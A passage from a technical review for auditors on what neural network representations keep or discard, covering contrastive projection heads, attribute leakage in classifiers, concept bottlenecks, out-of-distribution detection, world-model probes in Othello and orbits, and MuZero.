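| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

This reader got two thirds of the rotations right just before the head, but does no better than chance after it. The first row doesn't fit the pattern. Training penalised colour changes too, including the removal of all colour, yet greyscale copies remained easy to spot. One possible reason is that a greyscale copy is harder to match with its partner. The best forecast for it would then differ from the forecast for a coloured copy, and keeping that difference would help reduce the loss. But noise also makes copies harder to match, and the head nearly erased the noise. An auditor shouldn't assume that a penalty has worked without testing for the property itself.

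The head also keeps the training loss from degrading Z. Linear classifiers for ImageNet were over 10 percentage points more accurate when they used Z than when they used Z′. When Chen and colleagues trained the encoder without a head, so that the loss acted directly on Z, accuracy also fell by more than 10 points.

### What two copies don't share

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, worked out what contrastive training can cost a later user. Call the two copies, or views, V₁ and V₂. Contrastive training uses V₂ as the target for V₁, so a sufficient state of V₁ keeps everything that V₁ reveals about V₂. For a property Q, their theorem is

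I(Q;V₁) = I(Q;Z_min) + I(Q;V₁|V₂),

where Z_min is the minimal sufficient state. The last term is what V₁ reveals about Q to someone who already has V₂, and the minimal state loses all of it. Suppose V₁ shows a penny and a dime, while V₂ shows the same penny and a quarter. The minimal state records only the penny. If Q is the dime, V₁ carries 1 bit about it and the state carries none. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video and its soundtrack. What the two share is enough to identify a speaker, but not to track an object across the screen.

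The theorem assumes that the minimal state contains only what the views share, which isn't always possible. Suppose V₁ shows only the penny, and V₂ shows it wrongly 10% of the time. The views share 0.53 bits, so the formula gives a loss of 0.47 bits. But a state must record the penny exactly to predict V₂ as well as possible, so a sufficient state loses nothing. The formula is best read as an upper limit on what a sufficient state can lose.

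Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested the frozen encoder on other collections. They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards rebuilding the input from the state. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 85.8%, but it rose from 42.8% to 54.2% on a collection of flowers and from 92.4% to 95.8% on traffic signs. For an encoder trained on the larger ImageNet, the gains were mostly about one percentage point. Giving the term too much weight reduced accuracy again, probably because the state then kept too much irrelevant detail.

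Longer training had the opposite effect. Between 100 and 600 passes through the data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose while average accuracy on the other datasets fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that training gradually removes information that the views don't share. That is plausible, but they measured only what a linear classifier can use, so the state may still hold some of the information that seems to be missing.

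### Why the head helps

Chen and colleagues had only conjectured that the head takes the loss of information on itself. Developers have since added projection heads to many other training methods, including some that use labels. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, tried to explain the benefit with two inequalities. They assume that information flows in one direction, from the property Q to the image, then to Z, then to Z′ and finally to the training target Y. In the letters used here, their lower bound is

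I(Q;Z) ≥ I(Q;Y) − [ I(Z;Z′) − I(Z;Y) ].

The bracket measures the information Z′ keeps about the encoder's state beyond what is relevant to the target. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a good head should filter out everything irrelevant to the target, which makes the bracket small. But the bracket can't be negative, so the bound never guarantees more than I(Q;Y). The data processing inequality already guarantees that much for any head under the same assumptions.

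Their upper bound is more informative. It can be written as

I(Q;Z) ≤ I(Q;Z′) + H(Z|Z′),

which means that the encoder's state can carry at most what the head's output carries about Q plus whatever the head discards. If the head discards nothing, the encoder can't keep anything that the loss has driven out of Z′. A head that discards a lot leaves room for the encoder to keep more, but doesn't force it to.

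Restricting the head improved accuracy in the experiments, but accuracy fell again when the restrictions were too strong. On CIFAR-100, Ouyang and colleagues got 58.1% accuracy with the standard SimCLR head. Penalising the information shared by Z and Z′ raised this to 59.4%, rounding each number in Z′ to one of 30 values raised it to 60.2%, and a head that kept only a few active units reached 62.0%. All these figures are for recognising object classes, so an auditor can't use them to judge how well information about rotation or colour survives.

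It matters whether a developer has released the head's output or the encoder's state. The encoder's state is more likely to retain properties that varied between the copies, which the head's output may have lost. For a property like the angle of a scan, the encoder's state can give 68% accuracy when the head's output does little better than guessing.

### Classifiers that keep what nobody asked for

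An ordinary classifier's loss does not penalise it for keeping information about properties irrelevant to its task. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested what happens to such information in seven networks. They define overlearning as a network learning to recognise attributes outside its training objective. For each network, they trained a probe to predict a sensitive attribute from the last hidden layer, using half as many labelled examples as the original training set contained.

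They also tried two methods of removing each attribute, which they call censoring. Adversarial censoring trains the network so that a second network predicts the attribute poorly. The other method penalises the information the state carries about the input and the attribute. The table shows how often the reader predicted the attribute correctly.

| Data | Training target | Audited attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial | Information penalty |
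|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Risk of death | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not tested |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | not tested |
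| PIPA | Identity | Whether two faces come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

Without censoring, the reader did better than guessing on every task. Some of the attributes must be correlated with the targets, although Song and Shmatikov describe them as uncorrelated. A person's identity determines their gender label, and the type of scene determines whether it is indoors. But knowing only the gender would let someone identify the right person at most 2.8% of the time, far below the reader's 33.7%, so most of what the reader found was information that the target didn't require. Race is the clearest example, because it is almost unrelated to gender in the data.

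Race could be recovered from a network's internal representation even when it hadn't varied in training. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four. A second classifier, given the internal representations, identified race about 61% to 62% of the time, almost as often as with the network trained on all races. A developer can't censor an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data, because the censoring method has no examples to learn from.

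Where censoring was possible, it often failed or reduced accuracy on the target. Adversarial censoring on Twitter cut target accuracy from 76.2% to 58.0% and still left the author identifiable in a third of cases. On UTKFace it seemed to work better, lowering the reader's accuracy on race to 53.3% while hardly reducing accuracy on the target. But Song and Shmatikov then trained a converter to turn censored states into those of an uncensored network, and a reader of the converted states identified race with 59.4% accuracy. The converter can't have added information about the face, so the censored state must have contained it in a form that the original reader couldn't extract.

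Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't suppress such attributes, but one of their results is more encouraging. On Places365, the information penalty cut the reader's accuracy to 2.3%, no better than guessing from whether the scene is indoors, and conversion raised it only to 3.1%. Accuracy on the target fell by only 1.6 points.

Censoring one layer also leaves the others uncensored. When Song and Shmatikov censored the last hidden layer of the FaceScrub classifier, its accuracy on gender barely changed. They then built an identity classifier on top of an earlier layer of the same network and fine-tuned it on a small set of examples. It was 5.6 to 7.4 points more accurate than one trained from scratch on those examples. Strong censoring of the first layer blocked this reuse, but lowered accuracy on gender by 45 points, to the level of guessing.

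Networks may keep so much because different tasks rely on the same features. Song and Shmatikov found that, early in training, the early layers of a gender classifier come to resemble those of a network trained to recognise race or identity. Features such as edges and skin texture are presumably useful for all these tasks. They also suggest that varied training data leads to more general features, since a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50. Both explanations are conjectures. The table shows that the attributes survived, but it can't show that training brought them out, because it compares each reader with guessing and not with an untrained network.

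### Concept bottlenecks that leak

Some developers try to control what a state holds by using a concept bottleneck model, which reserves one part of its state for each named concept, such as a bird's wing colour, and predicts the target from those parts. A doctor or engineer can then inspect a predicted concept and correct it if it is wrong. The training loss rewards each part for predicting its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that this loss does not stop a part from carrying other information too. In the extreme case, one part could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

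The proposed fix is to add the missing penalty. A small extra function predicts each part of the state from its concept alone, and the loss grows with the gap between the prediction and the actual value. For a yes-or-no concept, for instance, the value should be near 3 for yes and −3 for no, and any other variation increases the loss.

One of their tests uses Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The target is the object's shape, and the named concepts are the remaining properties, such as the object's size and colour, except for three that the researchers held back: the floor colour and wall colour, which they class as related to the task, and the viewing angle, which they class as unrelated. They measured how much of the remaining uncertainty about each held-back property the state removes once the concepts are known.

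| Model | Floor and wall colour | Viewing angle | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% |
| With a light penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| With a heavy penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The concept bottleneck removes a fifth of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, though neither the concepts nor the target require it. The state must also contain the object's shape, because size and colour reveal too little about shape to explain the network's perfect accuracy. A light penalty removes the viewing angle without reducing accuracy, so that information was unnecessary and remained only because nothing in training penalized it. The heavy penalty removes the shape as well, and the network can no longer predict the target accurately.

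The comparison is imperfect because Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise to the states of the penalised models but not to those of the ordinary concept bottlenecks, and noise alone can hide small differences. The penalty also had much less effect on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, knowing the state of an ordinary concept bottleneck removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about held-back attributes, and a heavy penalty reduced this only to 17.6%.

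On some datasets, correcting several concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck increased its errors, which the researchers attributed to the extra information leaked into the concept values. Changing a value to fix the concept also changes whatever else that value encodes. An auditor who finds part of the state labelled "wing colour" should therefore test it for other properties before trusting the label.

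### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Safety engineers already rely on information that classifiers keep without being trained to. For example, a medical classifier should flag a picture unlike anything in its training data. Many detectors use the classifier's internal state to look for such inputs. Here Q is whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, which the classifier's loss does not measure.

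A common detector computes the Mahalanobis distance. For each class c, the engineer records the average state μ_c over the training examples, and a matrix Σ that describes how the states spread around these averages. The score of a new state z is its distance to the nearest class,

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to the score where the standard deviation is 4, but 16 where it is 0.5. An input with a high score counts as unfamiliar.

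In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is misconceived. The engineer wants to know whether the input is unusual, but the detector measures only whether the network's internal state is. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks need not learn what sets a dog apart from both. If the dog happens to share a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. ICML, a machine-learning conference, published a shorter version as a position paper, *Position* (2025).

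In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The states for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks evidently fit dogs too.

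The researchers then asked how much of the failure was due to the networks' states and how much to the detector. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using labelled states of both. A real detector has no such labels, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will appear. Even with the labels, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups when the unfamiliar images were similar to ImageNet. But it did much better than the Mahalanobis detector, so the states often contained useful information that the detector didn't use.

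Much of that gap came from directions in the state that have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. When Li and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the right directions.

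This also helps reconcile the result with overlearning. Song and Shmatikov's reader had thousands of labelled examples of the attribute it was trained to detect. The Mahalanobis detector had none, so its failure on dogs doesn't show that the state had lost the difference between dogs and cats. A nonlinear reader might succeed where a linear one fails, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call their labelled reader's errors irreducible for any method based on the state.

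Detectors that use the classifier's output have the same problem, because the classifier computes that output from the state. They also treat uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. The output can be uncertain for a training photograph that shows two kinds of object, and may be confident for a photograph of an unknown object. Across 14 networks, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

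Training for the property can help, but the result may not extend to all unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards. Performance also improves with model size, but slowly. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on a huge collection of internet images, the labelled linear reader still had an error of more than 5% on the hardest comparison.

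There seems to be no published rebuttal, and new detectors still rely on the disputed assumption. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) shows that the states of familiar images form tidy clusters by class, and assumes that unfamiliar images will fall outside them. The clusters don't guarantee this, since the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment fell inside the cluster for cats. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that familiar images produce larger activations than unfamiliar ones, averaged over a whole test set. A real difference in averages can be too small to help much in judging a single image. If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 0.1, the AUROC is only 0.53. Both detectors may work well on particular collections, but an engineer has to test them on the kinds of unfamiliar input that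 matter.

### What to expect from a new model

Irrelevance to the target is a poor reason to think a network has discarded a property. A training penalty for keeping the property is a better reason, and it works best in the parts of the network that the loss acts on directly. The table gives rough expectations for an auditor who has labelled examples of Q. These are based on a few dozen image networks, most of them small.

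| Did training work against Q? | Reading point | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The layer the penalty acts on | Q is often hard to read, but some penalties fail, as with greyscale copies in SimCLR |
| Yes | An earlier layer | Q is often still readable, as rotation was before SimCLR's head |
| No | The last hidden layer | Q is often partly readable, as race was in gender classifiers |
| No | An earlier layer | Q is usually at least as easy to read, if the target doesn't need it |

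Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the internal states of its network for detecting fluid around the lungs reveal which brand of scanner took an image. If the developer trained the network only on disease labels, the hospital should expect the states to reveal the brand and treat them as sensitive until a test shows otherwise. If the developer first trained an encoder on copies of images with altered contrast and sharpness, some traces of the brand may be gone, but the hospital would need to know whether it has the encoder's state or the output of a projection head. In either case, detecting images from a brand the network has never encountered is harder, because the hospital has no labelled examples to train a detector on.

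## Compare with what sequence predictors and planning agents keep

A sequence predictor learns to predict the next token, and an agent learns to earn reward. An auditor often wants to know about the situation behind the data, such as the position of the pieces in a game or the location of an object in a room, but neither network is directly trained to record it. Experimental results seem to conflict on how much of this information the network's state holds, partly because researchers have tested for it in different ways.

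### A test based on how a network learns

Most tests read a frozen network's state, but the inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues examines how the network generalises when it learns something new. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others when the data fit several. For example, a chess player who hears that a certain position wins a prize will expect the prize whatever order of moves led to that position, while someone who knows nothing about chess might expect it for any similar-looking list of moves.

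For a board game, the test works as follows:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Make a small dataset of 100 move sequences, each with the label of the position it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means continuing its training with the labels as the new target.
4. Record the copy's predictions for sequences outside the dataset.
5. Repeat with 100 datasets, and compare the predictions for many pairs of sequences.

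This gives two scores. The first measures how consistently the copies make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same position. The second measures how well they distinguish sequences that lead to different positions. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An auditor needs both scores, because a network that always predicts 0 scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a network that guesses at random for each sequence scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

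The test depends only on which inputs the network treats alike, so it works no matter how the network encodes the position. But the auditor must still propose what the network might be tracking, as with an ordinary probe.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues first applied the idea to planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of up to ten planets over time. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

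In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different conditions and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same conditions.

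They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Given the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure found the correct law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple reader that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

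The training objective gives little reason to expect the network's state to encode force. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which barely affects its orbit. In these simulations, a planet has at most 0.2% of the mass of its star, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in the larger test by including two correct forces from every test system in the training data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was still wrong, so the hidden mass can't be the whole explanation. A network can also forecast a planet's position from the shape of its orbit without computing a force, as Kepler did decades before Newton.

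### What pretraining did to Othello boards

The next tests used settings with a limited number of situations. On the line of five positions described earlier, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. After pretraining on next moves, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

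Othello is a harder case. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The networks trained on 20 million games, given only as lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. The table compares each pretrained network with one that starts from random weights and trains only on the small fine-tuning datasets.

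| Network | Same board treated alike: random start | Same board treated alike: pretrained | Boards told apart: random start | Boards told apart: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

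Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space networks, which carry a fixed-size state forward as recurrent networks do. A fall in the last pair of columns isn't bad in itself, because a network with random weights can tell boards apart just by treating nearly every sequence differently, including sequences that lead to the same board. In four of the networks, pretraining improved one score and worsened the other. The transformer became worse at telling boards apart, and its other score didn't improve.

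Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, which is the next-token partition. The transformer scored 0.458 at telling apart two boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 when the legal moves differed. The other four networks showed a similar gap. They also fine-tuned Mamba networks to reconstruct the whole board. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

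However, this grouping can't explain most of the transformer's drop from 0.843. The transformer's overall score of 0.624 is almost the same as its score for boards with different legal moves, which implies that only about 1% of the pairs had the same legal moves. Nearly all of the drop must have come from boards whose legal moves differ. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's score for telling boards apart rose to 0.853, but its score for treating the same board alike fell to 0.578. The test sequences were also unusual, because all 210 were ten-move openings that led to the same board, and the researchers compared the positions along the way.

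Pretraining helped the transformer learn facts about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to say whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% when training started from random weights. Pretraining also made it better at judging which half of the board held more black discs. It would have helped much less with questions like these if the network had kept only the legal moves.

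### Probes that read the board

Earlier, Kenneth Li and co-authors (2023) and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) had trained probes on the activations of Othello transformers and recovered the contents of the board's squares. Vafa and colleagues point out that the results depended on whether the labels described each disc as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it was or the opponent.

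Suppose a network stores, for each square, whether the disc there belongs to the player to move, and separately stores whether black is to move. The disc is black if both are true or both are false. The state therefore determines the disc's colour, but a linear probe can read who owns the disc and not its colour, because whether two values match is not a linear function of them. An auditor who probed only for colour could wrongly report that the network had lost the board state.

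As on the five-position line, two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different moves later. Representing them differently can therefore help a network predict later moves, even though predicting the next move doesn't require it.

### Beliefs that share a forecast

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether transformers keep distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. It uses processes small enough to solve exactly, each with a hidden condition that changes from step to step and determines which tokens can appear. A belief state is the set of probabilities that a perfect observer would assign to the possible hidden conditions after reading the tokens so far.

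One of their examples repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and reads 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who reads 1, 0 thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both observers give the next token a 50% chance of being 0. But the first is certain that the token after that will be 0, while the second gives this a 25% chance. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two beliefs, even though they lead to the same next-token forecast.

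Shai and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers and 64 activations per token in each layer. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the activations. The first process had three hidden conditions, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted, which the regression recovered from the final layer. The regression still worked on held-out data when they fitted it to only 20% of the examples, but it failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

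In the second process, two random bits precede a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. The regression couldn't recover them from any single layer, including the final one, but only from the activations of all layers together. The distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched differences in the next-token forecast with an R² of only 0.31.

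This fits the earlier point that a transformer's final layer at the last token needs to carry only the next forecast. Shai and colleagues argue that the state across all layers must hold everything relevant to the whole future for the network to predict as well as possible. They acknowledge that theory implies this for recurrent networks, but that it is only a hypothesis for transformers.

The evidence for the second process is somewhat weaker than for the first. Its regression uses several layers together, so it has several times as many coefficients to fit, and the held-out check the paper describes covers the first process. The researchers also didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without storing the belief states in a linear form.

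In Othello, the board serves as the belief state, because both players can see everything and the board largely determines which moves can follow. This helps explain why probes can find it. A belief state with a separate dimension for every possible board would not fit in any real network, so Shai and colleagues expect a compressed form. The contents of 64 squares, each black, white or empty, fit in about 101 bits.

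### Why the Othello results can all be true

The probe studies test whether the board is present in the network's state. A probe can use many labelled boards to find the directions that encode each square, and it can read from whichever layer works best. The inductive bias study tests whether the network relies on the board by default when it generalises from little data. It gives the network 100 examples with random labels and no hint that the board matters. If the network scores low, the board may still be present in its state.

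The layer a test reads from may also matter. Fine-tuning starts from a network whose final layers produce next-move forecasts. If those layers merge boards that earlier layers distinguish, the fine-tuned copy has to recover the difference before it can use it, and 100 examples may be too few for that. With more data it could succeed, which would fit the transformer's 95.6% accuracy at judging which player had more discs. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running both kinds of test on every layer of the same network.

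The orbit results can be read similarly. They show that the network doesn't use Newton's quantities to generalise, but not that a probe would fail to find them. Whether this distinction matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A successful probe is enough for a developer who only wants to read the board from a frozen network. But a developer who plans to fine-tune the network on a few examples, and hopes it will generalise according to the rules of the game, needs evidence that it generalises this way, which Vafa and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

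### Word pieces that fade from view

Language models also seem to discard details after using them. They often split a word into tokens that mean little on their own. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the model's state at the last token of a word still shows which tokens it has read.

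They trained a separate linear probe for each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next token or one of the three previous tokens. They then tested the probes on names such as "Star Wars" in factual sentences that the model could complete correctly. At most tokens, the probes could predict the current and previous tokens well into the network. At the last token of a name, but not the first, their accuracy for both current and previous tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. Accuracy also dropped this way at the last token of ordinary words that had been split into several tokens.

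Feucht and colleagues suggest that the early layers replace the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. That would make sense for prediction, because what follows "Star Wars" depends much more on the film than on the tokens that spell it. They tried to use the effect to list the words and names a model treats as units. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they extracted from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names, although some others were set phrases. The fading is therefore a weak guide to what a model treats as one unit.

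"Erasure" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports. The probes were linear, so they show only that the pieces became hard to read linearly, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different texts almost surely still have different states. The pieces also remain readable in the first layers and at their own positions, where later tokens can attend to them. An auditor who needs the exact spelling of a name, say to check whether a user has disguised a banned word, should read it there rather than at the end of the word in a deeper layer.

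### Agents that keep what affects reward

An agent chooses actions and is rewarded in training for their results. Some agents plan by trying out actions in a learned model of their environment. The model can rebuild the whole scene at every step, but that takes a lot of capacity, and much of the scene may be irrelevant. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, instead predicts only what it needs for planning, and it reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

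*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three networks. The first turns an observation into a state Z. The second takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward for that action. The third takes a state and predicts the policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action, and the value, which is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. During training, MuZero starts from a recorded observation and applies the recorded actions for several steps inside its model. The loss compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets, but it doesn't compare the predicted states with the actual scene.

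The aim is a value-equivalent model, which assigns each policy in a given set the same value as the real environment does. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every parcel it delivers and loses none for breaking a vase. If the vase never affects a delivery, every policy has the same value whether the vase is whole or broken. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot's state records the vase's condition.

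The set of policies matters as much as the reward. To be accurate for every policy, a model would have to predict what happens in every corridor of the warehouse. MuZero learns from its own behaviour, so a corridor the robot never enters has no effect on the loss. He and colleagues therefore expected MuZero's model to be unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For each agent, they compared the total reward its model predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned in the real game.

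The predictions for an agent's own behaviour were accurate over a step or two, but the error grew with the number of steps. The model's error tended to be larger for action sequences that its agent was less likely to choose, across every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. Planning with such a model can't easily lead an agent to a better policy, because the model's predictions don't identify it as better.

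MuZero normally limits this problem by using its learned policy to decide which actions to explore. When He and colleagues replaced that policy with one that gave every action equal weight, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned policy restored, planning stayed closer to actions that the model could be used to evaluate. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, so these tests don't measure how well the complete system plays.

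They also don't show what the state has lost. The second network may predict the next state badly even though the first recorded everything relevant about the current scene. An auditor would still have to probe the state for each fact to find out which are missing, including on scenes that the agent's behaviour rarely produces.

### Objectives that merge what an agent must distinguish

Developers often train an agent's encoder before they choose a reward. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, stresses that a state good enough for predicting observations may still be inadequate for choosing actions. Whether that happens depends on the exact objective, as Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, showed for three common ones. In the letters used here, with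 A for the agent's action and Z′ for a later state, the objectives maximise:

- **Forward information**, I(Z′; Z, A), which measures how well the current state and action together predict the next state.
- **State-only information**, I(Z′; Z), which measures how well the current state alone predicts a later one.
- **Inverse information**, I(A; Z′ | Z), which measures how well the two states together reveal the action between them.

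Rakelly and colleagues call a state sufficient for control if it merges two situations only when every action is worth the same in both. They prove that maximising forward information gives a sufficient state for any reward, provided the training data cover every situation and the agent can see everything relevant. The other two objectives can fail to give one even under these conditions.

The counterexample for state-only information has four states, A, B, C and D. From A and from D, the agent can reach either B or C, and only C gives a reward. The agent reaches C by pressing left in A but right in D. The training data come from an agent that presses left and right at random, so A and D lead to B and C with the same probabilities, and state-only information gives no reason to separate A from D.

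If B and C lead back to A or D, depending on the button, and all four situations are equally common, the effect of merging A and D can be calculated. With all four kept apart, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the current state removes 1 bit. Merging A and D lowers the total uncertainty to 1.5 bits, but knowing the current state still removes 1 bit, so the objective has the same value. Forward information falls from 2 bits to 1, because the merged state no longer shows which button leads where. In the paper's calculation, an agent that used the merged state earned only half as much reward as it could have.

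Inverse information fails for a different reason. The state only has to reveal what the agent did, so it can omit anything the agent doesn't control. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a traffic light. The driver's actions don't change the light, so a state trained on inverse information may omit its colour. Adding the current reward to the objective doesn't solve this in general, because two situations can have the same reward now and need different actions later.

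The researchers tested both failures in a simple video game in which a paddle has to catch falling fruit. They trained an encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it and trained an agent on its state. When the encoder was trained on inverse information, its state recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the agent learned more slowly and caught less. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. When the encoder was trained on state-only information, a reader did no better than chance at telling whether the gripper was open, and the agent moved under the fruit but opened and closed the gripper at random. The encoder trained on forward information did well in both versions. The gap between the objectives grew when the researchers added random coloured circles to the background.

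An encoder trained to maximize inverse information can lose what the agent doesn't control, while one trained to maximize state-only information can lose what the agent does control. An auditor who knows only that an encoder learned to "predict the future" can't tell which loss to look for, and should check whether the predictor received the agent's actions.

### A world model that follows only one ball

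Receiving the actions isn't always enough in practice. Many recent world models use joint-embedding prediction, in which an encoder turns each video frame into a state, and a predictor forecasts the next state from the current one and the agent's action. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the state that the encoder computes from the next frame:

‖Ẑ′ − Z′‖².

Because the network never has to rebuild the picture, it can ignore details such as the texture of the walls. But it can also reach a loss of zero by giving every frame the same state, which researchers call collapse. LeWorldModel (Maes et al., 2026) prevents this with a second loss term that pushes the states of different frames apart into a bell-shaped distribution.

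In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) show that a state can spread out and still omit an object. In their test, a white ball bounces around on its own and a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so its state must include both balls' positions.

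For pairs of frames, the researchers measured the distance between the two states and the distance between each ball's two positions. They then calculated the rank correlation between these distances, which is 1 if larger differences in position always go with larger differences between states, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The states still clearly differed from frame to frame, so they had not collapsed overall. When the agent planned four steps ahead by searching for actions that would bring its state close to the goal state, it succeeded only 1.1% of the time. Adding a training loss that rewarded encoding the objects' positions in the state raised this to 92.4%.

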